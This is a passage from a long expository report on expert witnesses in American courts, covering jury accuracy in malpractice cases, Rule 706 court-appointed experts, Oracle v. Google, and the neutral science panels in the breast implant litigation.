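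A jury that was never wrong would find for the patient in 32 of the 44 flagged cases (73%) and 8 of the 56 others (14%). Patients actually won 43% of the flagged cases and 9% of the others. The reviewers' mistakes could therefore account for every case that patients won against the reviewer's opinion, but only about half of the cases they lost despite a favorable opinion.

Reviewers may find fault too readily. They were looking for medical error, which is not quite the same as legal negligence, though Studdert and colleagues say experts struggle to explain the difference. But Peters describes research in which doctors were reluctant to call even clearly bad treatment negligent. When researchers showed doctors scenarios that a panel of senior physicians had judged clearly negligent, only 30% said the patient should be compensated. If the reviewers shared this reluctance, the cases they did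 call errors were probably strong ones, which makes the juries' decisions to reject them harder to defend.

The reviewers also knew how each claim had ended, because the outcome was in the file. Studdert and colleagues told them to ignore it, but people find that hard, and a reviewer who knows that a patient won may be more likely to conclude that there was an error. This would make the verdicts appear to match the reviews better than they do.

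Several earlier studies had a different weakness. As Studdert and colleagues point out, they relied on the insurer's own view of whether it could defend the claim. An insurer has good reason to want an honest assessment, since it loses money by fighting cases it should settle. But it also uses that assessment to decide which cases to fight, so the assessment helps determine which claims reach a jury.

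### The cases that juries never see

Few malpractice claims reach a jury. Wong, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15*, examined 6,779 closed claims by adults. Of these, 65.9% were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed and 22.8% were settled, so at most about one in nine can have ended in a verdict.

The claims that reach a verdict are unusual, particularly the strong ones. In Studdert's sample, 10% of the claims with an error went to a verdict, compared with 23% of those without. An insurer that thinks its doctor made a mistake usually settles, unless it expects to win anyway. The patient may have been likely to die even with good treatment, may make a poor witness, or may want far too much money, or the insurer may have found an excellent expert.

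The 50% figure covers only the few strong claims that go to trial. Of every 100 strong claims, 85 to 90 settle. Even if all the rest went to trial and patients lost half of them, juries would reject only five to eight of the original 100. The figure also doesn't show how juries would have decided the claims that settled. Patients would probably win more than half of strong claims if juries heard them all, because insurers can choose to fight the ones they are most likely to win.

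Selection doesn't fully excuse the losses, however. If insurers can identify strong claims that they will defeat at trial because their expert is more persuasive, then the side with the weaker evidence is winning those cases. Peters thinks that defendants have an advantage because they can find expert witnesses more easily and employ more experienced lawyers. Expert shopping works best for the side with the most experts willing to testify, and many doctors would rather defend a colleague than accuse one.

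### When jurors cannot decide

The law also favours the doctor when the jury is unsure. A patient must show that negligence was more likely than not, so jurors who consider the two experts equally convincing should find for the doctor. In the mock trials on flawed research, an opposing expert often made jurors doubt both experts without helping them see which one was right. In a malpractice trial, such doubt helps the doctor because the patient has to prove the case.

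Juries might therefore reject strong claims only because they can't tell which expert is right. Verdicts alone can't distinguish this from juries believing the wrong expert, but in either case a deserving patient gets nothing.

The burden of proof probably doesn't fully explain the gap between juries' verdicts and reviewers' findings. Judges apply the same burden, yet according to KevinMD, Peters said malpractice patients consistently did better before judges than before juries. Judges may understand the evidence better or defer less to doctors, but the cases may also differ, because lawyers have some say in whether a judge or a jury hears them. According to Day on Torts, Peters attributed most of the gap to ordinary differences of opinion among doctors. He also mentioned the burden of proof, doctors' social status, and the better lawyers and experts they can afford.

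### Inside the jury room

Win rates don't show how jurors reached their decisions. Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar and others gathered better evidence of this by recording civil juries for the Arizona Jury Project. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) describes how the Arizona Supreme Court let researchers film entire civil trials in Tucson, with two cameras near the ceiling of the jury room. The 50 trials yielded 5,276 pages of deliberation transcripts.

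Only four of the 50 trials were about malpractice, and more than half were about motor accidents. But experts testified in person in 43 of the trials, and both sides called experts in 24. Plaintiffs called 77 experts in total, and defendants called 45.

The jurors submitted 829 written questions during the trials. Diamond and colleagues classed almost half of them as cross-checking, in which jurors compare one piece of evidence with another to decide whom to believe. In one case, an expert had used Mr. X as a stand-in for the plaintiff when reconstructing an accident, and a juror asked, "How tall is Mr. X?" The juror had noticed that the reconstruction might be wrong if the two men differed in height.

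The Arizona jurors did better than most of the mock jurors, perhaps because the flaw was practical. Spotting that two men may differ in height takes less training than noticing that a study of rats has no control group. The Arizona jurors could also put questions to witnesses. In a national survey that Diamond and colleagues cite, judges and lawyers reported that jurors could do this in only 15% of state trials and 11% of federal ones.

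The sample has its own selection problem. More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but lawyers and their clients were less willing, and the researchers could film only 22% of the eligible trials. Jurors also knew about the cameras. Diamond and colleagues doubt that this changed their behavior much, because some jurors said and did things on camera that they presumably would not have wanted made public.

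Ivković and Hans (2003), in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials about what had made an expert credible. They concluded that jurors consider an expert's credentials and motives as well as what she says. Interviews are weaker evidence than recordings, because a juror who was swayed by a confident manner may sincerely remember being persuaded by the facts.

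### The argument over juries

Vidmar, Diamond and Valerie Hans, a law professor at Cornell, have been among the jury's main academic defenders. Vidmar wrote a book in 1995 disputing what he called myths about incompetent malpractice juries. Hans defends juries more broadly, using evidence from real trials. Several teams have compared verdicts with features of the case and consistently found that the strength of the evidence predicts the verdict better than anything else. Judges and juries disagree mostly over cases in which either verdict would be reasonable.

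The finding about strength of evidence is less reassuring when jurors rate the evidence themselves, because a juror misled by a clever expert will think that side's evidence is strong and then vote for it. Judges' ratings are better, but the judge has heard the same expert. Reviews by outside doctors avoid this problem, which makes the malpractice studies especially useful despite their faults.

Hans also argues that jurors do not need to understand the science as well as a scientist does. In one of the complex trials Richard Lempert examined, a trade secrets case, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but he thought all but one of them favoured a sensible verdict because the case did not really depend on the chemistry. This argument applies to many lawsuits, but less so to a malpractice trial where the whole dispute is whether a surgeon should have operated sooner.

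Also, some mistakes are not the jury's fault. Lempert describes a trial about polluted groundwater in which jurors asked the judge to explain a question on the verdict form. They misread his confusing reply and gave inconsistent answers, and the verdict was set aside.

Critics see juror confusion as a reason to stop using juries in malpractice cases. *Why juries struggle with medical malpractice cases* (Lazarus, 2026) describes a recent trial in Philadelphia where a juror stood up during the reading of the verdict and told the judge, "I think I misunderstood your question." The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued for special medical courts, citing a 2003 trial over a baby's infection in which the judge told jurors to decide "which conflicting stories you will accept".

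Anecdotes like these can't show how often juries go wrong. A better argument comes from an advocate of medical courts, quoted by Peters, who says that a justice system should not err in one case out of four. Peters replies that experts disagree with each other about as often, which would be a good answer if the disagreements favoured doctors and patients equally. In the worked example with a perfect jury, the reviewers' mistakes produced 12 mismatches in the doctor's favour for every 8 in the patient's. In Studdert's trials the ratio was 52 to 11, nearly five to one.

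In Studdert's sample, the average claim closed five years after the injury. For every dollar that patients received, another 54 cents went to costs such as lawyers, experts and courts. Nearly 80% of these costs came from claims in which the reviewer had found an error.

Defenders of juries reply that critics must compare juries with a real alternative. For Hans, that alternative is the judge, who may know no more science than the jurors. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, accept that both may struggle with "intelligently resolving conflicts between experts". A medical court could instead ask a neutral doctor, much as the researchers did. But Studdert's reviewers often disagreed about missed diagnoses, so the result in those cases could depend on which doctor the court asked.

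## Why American judges rarely appoint their own experts

Under Rule 706, any federal judge in the United States can appoint a neutral doctor, or an expert in any other field, and make the parties pay, but judges seldom do. Willging (1986) wrote *Court-Appointed Experts* for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. He searched two legal databases and found only 37 cases in which a judge had appointed an expert under the rule or discussed doing so at length. He listed several possible reasons for the low number, but nobody had tested them.

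For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging surveyed judges about appointing experts. In 1988 they sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. They then interviewed 68 judges who had appointed experts, along with some who had not. The answers predate *Daubert*, which gave judges more reason to want scientific help.

Only 86 of the judges, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done it only once. Cecil and Willging estimated that the 86 had made about 225 appointments in all, far more than the published decisions suggest but still very few. In the year to June 1990, 9,263 federal civil cases ended during or after a trial. Even if the judges had made all 225 appointments that year, there would have been only one for every 41 trials.

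Of the 385 judges who answered the question, 87% thought court-appointed experts were likely to help in at least some kinds of case. The judges also had opportunities to appoint them. Of 38 judges who had made a single appointment, 29 said their most recent trial had included scientific or technical evidence.

### Why they held back

Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Of these, 63 had appointed an expert and 18 had not. Each judge could give more than one reason.

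| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Appointing an expert is an extraordinary step, and few cases need it | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Neutral experts are hard to find | 14 |
| Paying the expert is difficult | 14 |
| Judges notice the need too late | 13 |
| Judges do not know the procedure | 11 |

When the questionnaire asked which kinds of case might call for a court-appointed expert, judges most often named patent cases, which 176 of them mentioned. Many also named antitrust. Such trials are rare, with 96 patent cases and one antitrust case among the 9,263. But the appointments judges had actually made suggest a wider use. In the interviews, they most often described appointing doctors, in 24 cases, 13 of which concerned poor medical care, a common kind of dispute.

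Judges who had never appointed an expert were more likely to mention respect for the adversarial system. Of those 18, 13 did, compared with 26 of the 63 who had appointed one. One former litigator did not see why he would be "better equipped than the lawyers to find a top-flight person". Another judge trusted lawyers to expose the flaws in each other's experts and the jury to decide who was credible. The experiments on flawed research give little support to that trust in the jury.

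Judges who did appoint an expert usually felt that the lawyers had not given them a sound basis for a decision. Of the 45 who had made one appointment, 27 described a case in which both sides had experts, who often contradicted each other on nearly every issue. Another 13 described a case in which at least one side had no expert, typically because it could not afford one.

In one case, the plaintiffs sued to stop construction of a school for children with multiple handicaps because they believed the site lay on an earthquake fault. Both sides had outstanding experts who, in the judge's opinion, "had become advocates". He could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, but the defendants had refused to allow the tests that might have proved it. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the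 judge let construction go ahead. More argument could not have settled the question, because neither side had the evidence.

The drafters of Rule 706 hoped that the threat of a neutral expert alone would restrain the parties' experts. About a third of the judges who had made a single appointment said they had used the threat to encourage a settlement. One liked to "huff and puff" about appointing somebody when the parties' experts agreed on almost nothing. Another, who had never appointed an expert, said that once he raised the possibility, the lawyers either settled or toned down their expert's position. Nobody can tell how often this works, because when the threat succeeds, the judge doesn't make an appointment that could be counted.

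### Timing, money and friends

Judges often learn that two experts are irreconcilable only by hearing them, after the trial has begun. A judge can then pause for weeks while a new expert works only if no jury is waiting. Cecil and Willging found 21 judges who had appointed an expert just before or during a trial without a jury, and only one who had done so in a jury trial. Only about one in five of the court-appointed experts who testified did so before a jury, although Hand worried most about jurors.

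If a judge appoints an expert early, the case may settle and waste the expert's work, a risk one judge described as getting "all dressed up with no place to go".

Lawyers know sooner than the judge how far apart the experts are, but they rarely ask for a neutral one. The judge had suggested it in 54 of 61 cases. The side with the better evidence ought to welcome a neutral opinion, and one judge said that if he were back in private practice, he would tell the court that any neutral expert would agree with his side. But a lawyer knows what her own expert will say, and if she asks for a neutral one, her client may end up paying for the testimony that loses the case.

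Judges usually split the expert's fee between the parties and had the loser reimburse the winner. One judge called this "a bitter pill" for a party the testimony had harmed. Some parties refused to pay, and in several cases the judge had to issue an injunction. If one side is too poor to pay, the judge can charge the whole fee to the other, but many of the judges interviewed were unwilling to do that and said they would decide on the evidence they had. A litigant who cannot afford an expert is therefore unlikely to get one from the court either.

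Fourteen judges mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral expert, but only 6 of the 66 who described an appointment had found it hard, possibly because judges often turned to people they knew. In 41 of the 66 cases the judge chose the expert without suggestions from the parties, and in 29 of those he used personal or professional contacts. Some judges appointed friends or former law clerks, and one consulted his wife, who worked in the field. In nine cases the judge asked a medical school or similar institution, which Cecil and Willging thought a better way to find someone both skilled and neutral. They saw no sign that the informal appointments had done harm, but they were unlikely to learn of any by interviewing the judges who made them.

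The American Association for the Advancement of Science later set up a project that gave judges the names of qualified scientists who were willing to serve (Hess 2001, *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*). In CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, Cecil said that appointments were still rare but increasing somewhat, and recalled that he had once found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than examples of them. Appointments of neutral economists were especially rare. In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, Sidak (2013) knew of only five publicly reported cases by March 2013, apart from a large antitrust settlement and the patent cases of Richard Posner, a judge who was enthusiastic about the practice.

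### How often the court's expert prevails

Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the outcome of the disputed issue had matched the expert's advice. Judges reported a match in 51 of 58 answers and a mismatch in two, both times because a judge sitting without a jury decided the case on legal grounds. In the other five, two experts had only explained the technical issues, and three judges had combined the expert's information with other evidence.

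Judges and juries both seemed impressed. One judge called his expert "probably the most wonderful man I ever met". In nine of 12 jury trials with a court-appointed expert, the judge thought the expert had dominated. In one trial, a court-appointed doctor examined each of the many workers who claimed that conditions at work had injured them. The jury followed his findings each time, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the defendant. This is better evidence of the doctor's influence than a single matching verdict would be, because the jury's decisions varied from worker to worker as his findings did.

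Judge Carl Rubin of Ohio routinely appointed doctors in asbestos lawsuits when the parties' doctors flatly disagreed. At trial, Rubin himself called the appointed doctor to testify and asked how the doctor had prepared, whether he had an opinion on the plaintiff's illness, and what it was. Both sides could then cross-examine him. Juries agreed with the court's doctor in 13 of 16 cases.

If the juries had decided by coin toss, they would have agreed with the doctor in 13 or more of the 16 cases only about 1% of the time. But juries that ignored him could have agreed with him more often than that if both they and he usually went against plaintiffs. Suppose he found no asbestos disease in 80% of plaintiffs, and juries would have rejected 70% of the claims anyway. They would then agree with him 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or in about 10 of the 16 cases, and would reach 13 or more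 about 9% of the time. Rubin's figures suggest that juries listened to the doctor, but do not show how much.

The 51 matches have a similar weakness, because an outcome can match an expert's advice without the expert having caused it. Of the 51 judges, 21 volunteered that the advice had not been the only factor, or even the main one. Seven of those 21 cases settled. In most of the 51 cases, the person who followed the advice had also chosen the expert.

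If courts defer to their own experts, someone needs to catch the experts' mistakes. Cross-examination seems to have done little. Of 20 judges whose experts had testified, 15 said that at least one side had cross-examined, but none said the questioning had even slightly unsettled the expert. More than half of the judges had also spoken to the expert without the parties present. About half of those kept to practical matters such as the expert's availability, while the rest sometimes discussed the science. In one long trial, the parties allowed the expert to sit with the judge throughout and discuss the evidence during breaks. Neither the judge nor the expert told the parties what they had discussed, so the lawyers could not correct any errors. Hess feared that the parties would lose the protections of the adversarial system if judges often used such private advisers.

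### Mock jurors who were not impressed

The committee that drafted Rule 706 warned that a court's expert might acquire an "aura of infallibility". Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, looked for this effect in an experiment with 686 registered voters, most of whom deliberated as jurors. The voters watched a re-enacted rape trial on video. In some versions an expert testified about rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of psychological reactions to rape, and in others about a lie detector test. The expert worked for one side or for neither, and gave either one-sided or balanced testimony. A control group heard no expert.

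The mock jurors gave no more weight to the neutral expert than to the partisan one, and those who deliberated were less responsive to what the neutral expert said. This could mean that a neutral label makes jurors listen less carefully. But the experiment used only two kinds of expert evidence, and people may have firm opinions about lie detectors whoever presents the results.

Cecil and Willging knew of this experiment and were wary of overstating their own finding. They pointed out that judges appoint experts mainly when the parties have offered no credible evidence on an issue or their experts cancel each other out. In such cases almost any further testimony would be decisive.

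Suppose that jurors treat every expert alike, and that an expert's testimony triples the odds they give the side it supports. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, the testimony raises that side's chance of being right from 50% to 75%, and the side wins. If the other evidence gives the side only a 10% chance, the testimony raises it to 25%, and the side still loses. If a judge appoints experts only in evenly balanced cases, every verdict will therefore follow the appointed expert, even though jurors give her no more weight than any other expert.

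Selection could therefore explain both results, but nobody knows how the judges' cases would have ended without the expert. Neutrality may also matter more when jurors can compare a neutral expert with a hired one. Blinded experts did have an advantage in Robertson and Yokum's mock malpractice trial, where jurors heard an expert from each side.

### Whether any expert is neutral

Some critics think the neutrality of court-appointed experts is an illusion. Bernard Diamond, a psychiatrist, argued in 1959 that even an expert who starts out impartial becomes an advocate for her own opinion once she forms it. In 1998 the law professor Ellen Deason criticised the idea that science gives courts facts free of the scientist's own assumptions. Keith Findley, a law professor quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Is an adversarial justice system compatible with good science?*, accepts that court-appointed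 experts can sometimes reduce bias but thinks it is dangerous to assume they are truly neutral. Some of the judges interviewed had the same worry. One said that to appoint an expert "is to decide the case", because the expert will decide it according to personal values.

How much this matters depends on how divided the field is. If toxicologists are divided nine to one, as in the solvent case, an expert chosen at random will give the majority view 90% of the time. If they are divided six to four, that falls to 60%, and the jury may mistake her opinion for a settled answer. Appointing three experts and following the majority would raise the chance of getting the field's majority view to 97% in the first case, but only to 65% in the second. When a field is badly divided, the most useful thing a neutral expert can do is tell the jury so, which a hired expert may have good reason not to do.

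Supporters of more appointments compare neutral experts with hired ones rather than with an ideal. Gross, one of these supporters, argued that lawyers created the kind of expert witness they now despise. Sidak describes several appeals in which Posner argued for appointing neutral experts. In a 2002 lawsuit over the price of corn syrup, Posner urged the trial judge to appoint an economist instead of leaving himself and the jury "completely at the mercy of the parties' warring experts". He admitted that jurors might not fully understand a neutral expert, but wrote that they would know the expert had "no axe to grind" and could to some degree take the testimony on faith.

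Neutral experts do more to address Jessel's concern about bias than Hand's concern about jurors' ability to judge expert testimony. A neutral expert has no client to please, but jurors who take her word on faith are no better than before at noticing her mistakes. To keep judges from appointing their friends, Posner suggested in a 1994 trademark case that the two sides' hired experts should choose a neutral third.

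Sidak, whom Posner appointed to assess damages in a patent case, wrote that the benefits of using more neutral economists would "surely exceed the costs". He chairs a firm that sells expert services, so he stands to gain if judges take his advice. He also makes a narrower, more persuasive argument that many business lawsuits require someone to calculate damages from large amounts of data, so economists could help in far more than the rare and extraordinary cases for which judges usually reserve Rule 706.

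### A neutral economist in *Oracle v. Google*

In 2010 the software company Oracle sued Google for using parts of Oracle's Java programming platform in Android, Google's mobile phone system. Oracle's economist, Iain Cockburn, first put the damages at between $1.4 billion and $6.1 billion. Google argued that it owed nothing, or $100 million at most. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in his *Memorandum Opinion Regarding Rule 706 Expert* that this gap and the complexity of the damages had persuaded him to appoint a neutral economist.

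Alsup avoided most of the problems that the earlier judges had described. He raised the idea in July 2011, well before the trial, and asked the parties to agree on two local candidates. When they could not, he let them look outside the area, and they agreed on two. He chose James Kearl of Brigham Young University. Each company paid half of Kearl's bills, and a lawyer volunteered to represent him for free.

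Meanwhile Alsup rejected Cockburn's first report and part of his second. In the third, Cockburn calculated a total of about $1 billion before some possible reductions. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Google's Daubert Motion*, Alsup pointed out a weakness that Google's lawyers had missed. Cockburn relied on three studies of how value is spread among patents. The top 1% of patents held 42% of the value in one study and 78% in another. Alsup doubted that three such different results could predict a fourth. But Google's lawyers did not take up the criticism even after he raised it at a hearing, so he did not exclude the evidence on that ground.

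Kearl delivered his report in March 2012, and less than two weeks later both companies asked Alsup to exclude parts of it. Google objected to Kearl's opinion that a licence for the disputed material would have been worth as much as one for Oracle's whole portfolio of mobile Java rights. Kearl compared Google to someone who subscribes to a 100-page magazine for one page and has to pay for all of it. Alsup struck out this argument in his *Order Regarding Daubert Motions Against Dr. James Kearl* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), because the law entitled Oracle to payment only for what Google had used without permission.

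Oracle objected that Kearl had allowed Google to deduct about $700 million in expenses. Kearl was a neutral expert, but he had taken the figures from Google's expert, who had taken them from Google's accounts. Alsup let the deduction stand for the time being, provided a Google witness could vouch for the accounts at trial.

Later Oracle tried to remove Kearl altogether. After accepting the appointment, he had also worked as an expert for Samsung, which was suing Apple over patents while defending itself against Apple's claims. Google was helping to fund that defence, so Oracle argued that Kearl was biased towards Google. Alsup (2015) rejected this argument in *Order Denying Oracle's Motion to Disqualify Rule 706 Expert*, because Kearl had only valued the Samsung patents that Apple was accused of using, and Google had not paid for that part of the case. Oracle's complaint was weak, but courts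 do face a difficulty in finding neutral experts, since economists who are good at explaining damages to juries are likely to have clients of their own.

In 2016 it was Google that asked Alsup to disregard a new assessment by the court's expert, which could put the damages at nearly $9 billion, according to Fortune's *Google Says It Doesn't Owe Oracle More Than $8 Billion in Damages* (2016). Alsup (2016), in *Memorandum Opinion re Motions in Limine Concerning Rule 706 Expert*, again excluded parts of Kearl's analysis. Kearl had adopted the method of Google's expert on one disputed cost, but he offered to change his estimate if Oracle turned out to be right about Google's accounting, which a hired expert would have had less reason to do.

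Neither company treated Kearl as infallible, and Alsup corrected him much as he had corrected Cockburn. But few litigants can spend as much as Oracle and Google on finding an expert's mistakes. The jury never had to choose between the estimates, because in 2016 it decided that Google had made fair use of Java and owed nothing. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the use was fair.

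## The science panel in the breast implant lawsuits

In the 1990s, two federal judges asked neutral scientists whether silicone breast implants make women ill, a question American juries had been deciding case by case. The women who sued claimed that silicone disturbed the immune system. Some had recognised connective tissue diseases, such as lupus or scleroderma. Others had what their lawyers called atypical connective tissue disease, a mixture of common symptoms such as fatigue and aching joints. Many women also complained of local harm, such as ruptured implants, but the judges did not ask the scientists about that.

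### Verdicts before the research

Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants* lists the early verdicts. In 1984 a San Francisco jury awarded Maria Stern $1.7 million against the manufacturer Dow Corning. Her lawyer had found damaging company documents, and her experts had a theory about how silicone affects the immune system. Mariann Hopkins won $7.3 million in 1991. In 1992 a Houston jury awarded Pamela Johnson $25 million, although expert witnesses and lawyers admitted that her symptoms amounted to "a bad flu". Dow Corning faced 137 lawsuits at the end of 1991 and 19,092 at the end of 1994.

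These juries had almost no research to go on. Marcia Angell, an editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, recalls in an account published by PBS that she received the first epidemiological study of the question in 1994. That study, from the Mayo Clinic, found no increase in connective tissue disease among women with implants. A Harvard study of nurses also found no increase the following year.

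Because a plaintiff has to prove her case, the lack of research should have helped the manufacturers. But the jurors had also seen the company documents, and $20 million of Johnson's award was meant to punish the manufacturer. The verdicts are therefore a poor test of how well jurors judged the science.

Three manufacturers signed a $3.75 billion settlement in March 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3.75-Billion Settlement OKd in Implant Suits*, about three months before the Mayo study appeared. Women with certain illnesses could collect without proving that implants had caused their illnesses. About 440,000 women registered. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995, and the other companies replaced the deal with a less generous one. By the end of that year, Dow Corning had won eight trials, lost six and had a split decision in another, although more than 20 studies had failed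 to support a link between implants and autoimmune disease.

The federal courts had sent their implant cases, eventually more than 27,000, to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama to be prepared for trial together. In 1994 one manufacturer suggested that he appoint a national panel of experts. He declined because he thought a panel would be expensive and the science was changing too fast. Schachtman Law's *Access to a Study Protocol & Underlying Data Reveals a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Test* (2024) adds that Pointer did not think it was his job to decide which experts could testify. He began returning cases to their original courts, and about 70 went to Judge Robert Jones in Oregon.

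### Four advisers in Oregon

The manufacturers asked Jones to exclude the women's experts under *Daubert*. He wanted scientists to advise him on the 25 motions, not to testify, so he relied on the court's general powers instead of Rule 706. He asked his first cousin Richard Jones, an emeritus professor of biochemistry, to help find them, and the lawyers did not object.

*Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), an evaluation of both judges' experiments for the Federal Judicial Center, reports that the professor started with about 75 names and soon ran short of candidates. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists, the doctors who treat connective tissue disease, had publicly endorsed a newspaper article saying that implants did not cause it. Many toxicologists had worked for the manufacturers. The judge ended up with an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist from Seattle,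 and a biochemist in place of the toxicologist he could not find. His standard of neutrality had ruled out most local specialists because they held an opinion, whether or not the evidence justified it.

At a four-day hearing in August 1996, the parties' experts testified one subject at a time. Lawyers, Judge Jones and the advisers questioned them, but Jones did not allow questions about bias or research funding. He then gave the advisers five questions, which are set out in full in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (Jones, 1996). The advisers had to consider whether each expert had used sound reasoning and reliable data, whether these supported the expert's conclusions, and whether the data applied to the disease in dispute. They also had to consider what role other evidence might have if epidemiological studies were missing or inconclusive.

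The advisers delivered separate reports about four months after the search began. Three found little support for the women's experts. The epidemiologist thought that the women's epidemiologists had generally reasoned as others in the field do, but Jones excluded their testimony anyway. Under Oregon law a woman had to show that implants had probably caused her illness. By the reasoning in the solvent case, this meant showing that implants more than doubled the risk, and none of the 16 studies her side relied on showed an increase that large.

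Jones had assured the immunologist that lawyers would not question the advisers. When the women's lawyers objected, he gave both sides a short hearing, held three days after the advisers' reports arrived and limited to the reports' scientific basis. Almost all the women's lawyers, several of the manufacturers' lawyers and one adviser thought the hearing inadequate. In December 1996 Jones excluded all expert testimony that implants caused disease throughout the body, but he delayed the ruling's effect because Pointer had already appointed a national panel.

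### The national panel

Pointer had changed his mind at the request of the women's national lawyers. Judges in New York had also started looking for neutral experts, and the lawyers feared that a series of local panels would exhaust their resources and keep their experts out of court. One lawyer called the national panel "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive". The manufacturers now opposed the panel. Pointer wondered in a footnote whether they secretly wanted it, like Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begs not to be thrown into the briar patch when he wants to go there.

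A law professor, a mathematician, a physicist and three doctors spent six months choosing the panel and spoke to hundreds of scientists. They rejected anyone who had studied implants or taken a public position on them. They spent about half their time on conflicts of interest. One candidate told them by phone that he had none, but when they asked him to sign a form, he revealed that a manufacturer had paid him a five-figure sum to testify six months earlier. The four scientists eventually appointed were an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist, all of whom had at first refused.

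Pointer asked the panel whether existing research gave a reliable and reasonable basis for concluding that silicone gel implants cause or worsen connective tissue disease (classic or atypical) or immune system disorders. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree.

The parties sent the panel about 35 feet of documents. Panel members also searched the literature themselves but rarely found anything the parties did not supply at some stage. This supports the traditional claim that opposing sides are good at finding evidence, at least when both can afford the search. The panel was more useful for judging the evidence. One lawyer said the parties' experts were more candid in front of fellow scientists and made admissions they would not normally have made before trial.

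Pointer appointed a lawyer, John Kobayashi, to represent the panel and handle its contact with the court and the parties. Kobayashi wanted panel members to talk to each other only with an attorney from his office on the line, hoping this would keep their conversations confidential. The members found this awkward and soon stopped. The rules also discouraged them from asking colleagues for help, which scientists normally do when they enter a new field.

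Despite these precautions, one panel member discussed important studies and the merits of the legal claims with a scientist she did not know was a paid consultant for a manufacturer. The consultant recommended a book that favoured the manufacturers' side, and the panel member suggested the consultant as a speaker at one of the panel's meetings.

### The panel's answer

In November 1998 all four panel members signed a report that found no reliable scientific basis for concluding that the implants caused the diseases in question. Each had written one chapter. *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (Institute of Medicine, 1999) describes their methods. The toxicologist reviewed 17 animal models of autoimmune disease and found weak evidence of an effect from silicone in only two. The immunologist found no consistent sign that implants altered women's immune systems. The epidemiologist pooled 20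 studies and found no meaningful link with connective tissue disease. Her analysis could have detected a 20% to 80% increase in risk, depending on the disease.

The rheumatologist looked for evidence on 48 symptoms that women had blamed on their implants. No study had data on 25 of them. For 17, no study found a clear increase, and for the other six, the studies disagreed. So the panel found no link for more than half of the symptoms because nobody had properly looked for one. This still correctly answered Pointer's question, which was about what the existing research could support.

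One of the women's lawyers objected that the panel had asked for more certainty than the law does. Pointer had told its members to use the standard of proof in their own fields, and scientists usually want stronger evidence than the legal standard of "more likely than not". Others complained that the panel had no pathologist or polymer chemist and had ignored doctors' reports of women who recovered after having their implants removed.

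### Cross-examining neutral scientists

Pointer's panel members were witnesses under Rule 706, so the lawyers could question them at length. One lawyer asked a member whether she took her Hippocratic oath seriously. In February 1999 each side could question each member for up to three hours, using questions submitted in advance. In April the lawyers questioned them again for eight days on video, so courts across the country could play the recording instead of calling the scientists to every trial.

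Some panel members were outraged that lawyers could demand their private notes. One thought that the report should be judged on its scientific merit and that "science was not served by this adversarial proceeding". But the questioning uncovered a possible conflict of interest that the screening had missed.

A week before the filming, the women's lawyers asked Pointer to dismiss the panel and discard its report. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* reported their allegations about Peter Tugwell, the rheumatologist, and Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the manufacturers. The lawyers said he had asked the company to support a medical conference, accepted $750 to discuss arthritis drugs at a meeting, and signed an agreement to take part in an arthritis drug study at his hospital. The company replied that these dealings were minimal, proper, and unrelated to implants.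 Tugwell had disclosed a $5,000 conference donation from one manufacturer during the screening, but not $500 from another.

Pointer refused the request. He found that the panel member's work had been "impartial, unbiased, neutral, objective", and pointed out that he had deliberately allowed contact with manufacturers on other subjects. He thought a total ban would have excluded many of the best-qualified academics, and at least one panel member would not have agreed to serve under stricter rules. He still let the women's lawyers ask on video about the payments.

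Pointer blamed the dispute partly on a "cultural chasm" between scientists and lawyers. Scientists judge research by what is in the paper and may be insulted by questions about the author's motives, while lawyers assume that motives may have influenced the result. The experiments on forensic psychologists suggest that the lawyers are right to ask about motives. But those psychologists knew which side they were working for, and a $750 fee for work on an unrelated subject is a much weaker reason to favour the company that paid it. Pointer later said he should have put his instructions on conflicts in writing.

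### What happened to the claims

Few juries saw the panel. In July 1998, before the panel finished its report, Dow Corning agreed to pay $3.2 billion to settle tens of thousands of claims. Some lawyers believed that the prospect of the report had encouraged settlements. Pointer told Hooper and colleagues that after the report, cases kept settling at about the same rate but for less money, because claims of disease throughout the body had lost their value. The Oregon cases also settled, so no appeals court reviewed Jones's ruling. Other federal judges cited the panel, along with other research, when they excluded experts who blamed implants for such diseases.

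In January 1999, soon after the report came out, a jury in Washington, D.C., awarded $10 million to a woman who blamed her implants for scleroderma. The judge had not let the jurors hear the panel's findings, and later overturned the verdict because there was no reliable scientific evidence for it. This one case can't show what the jurors would have done if they had heard from the panel, but it suggests that judges were more willing than jurors to reject the claims.

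Lawyers' opinions of the process mostly reflected whether the result helped their side. Manufacturers' lawyers liked it, and one said that the report gave judges without scientific training "the courage and confidence to rule". Most of the women's lawyers thought the process nearly worthless. All four panel members said they would consider serving again, though perhaps on different terms.

### How the answer has aged

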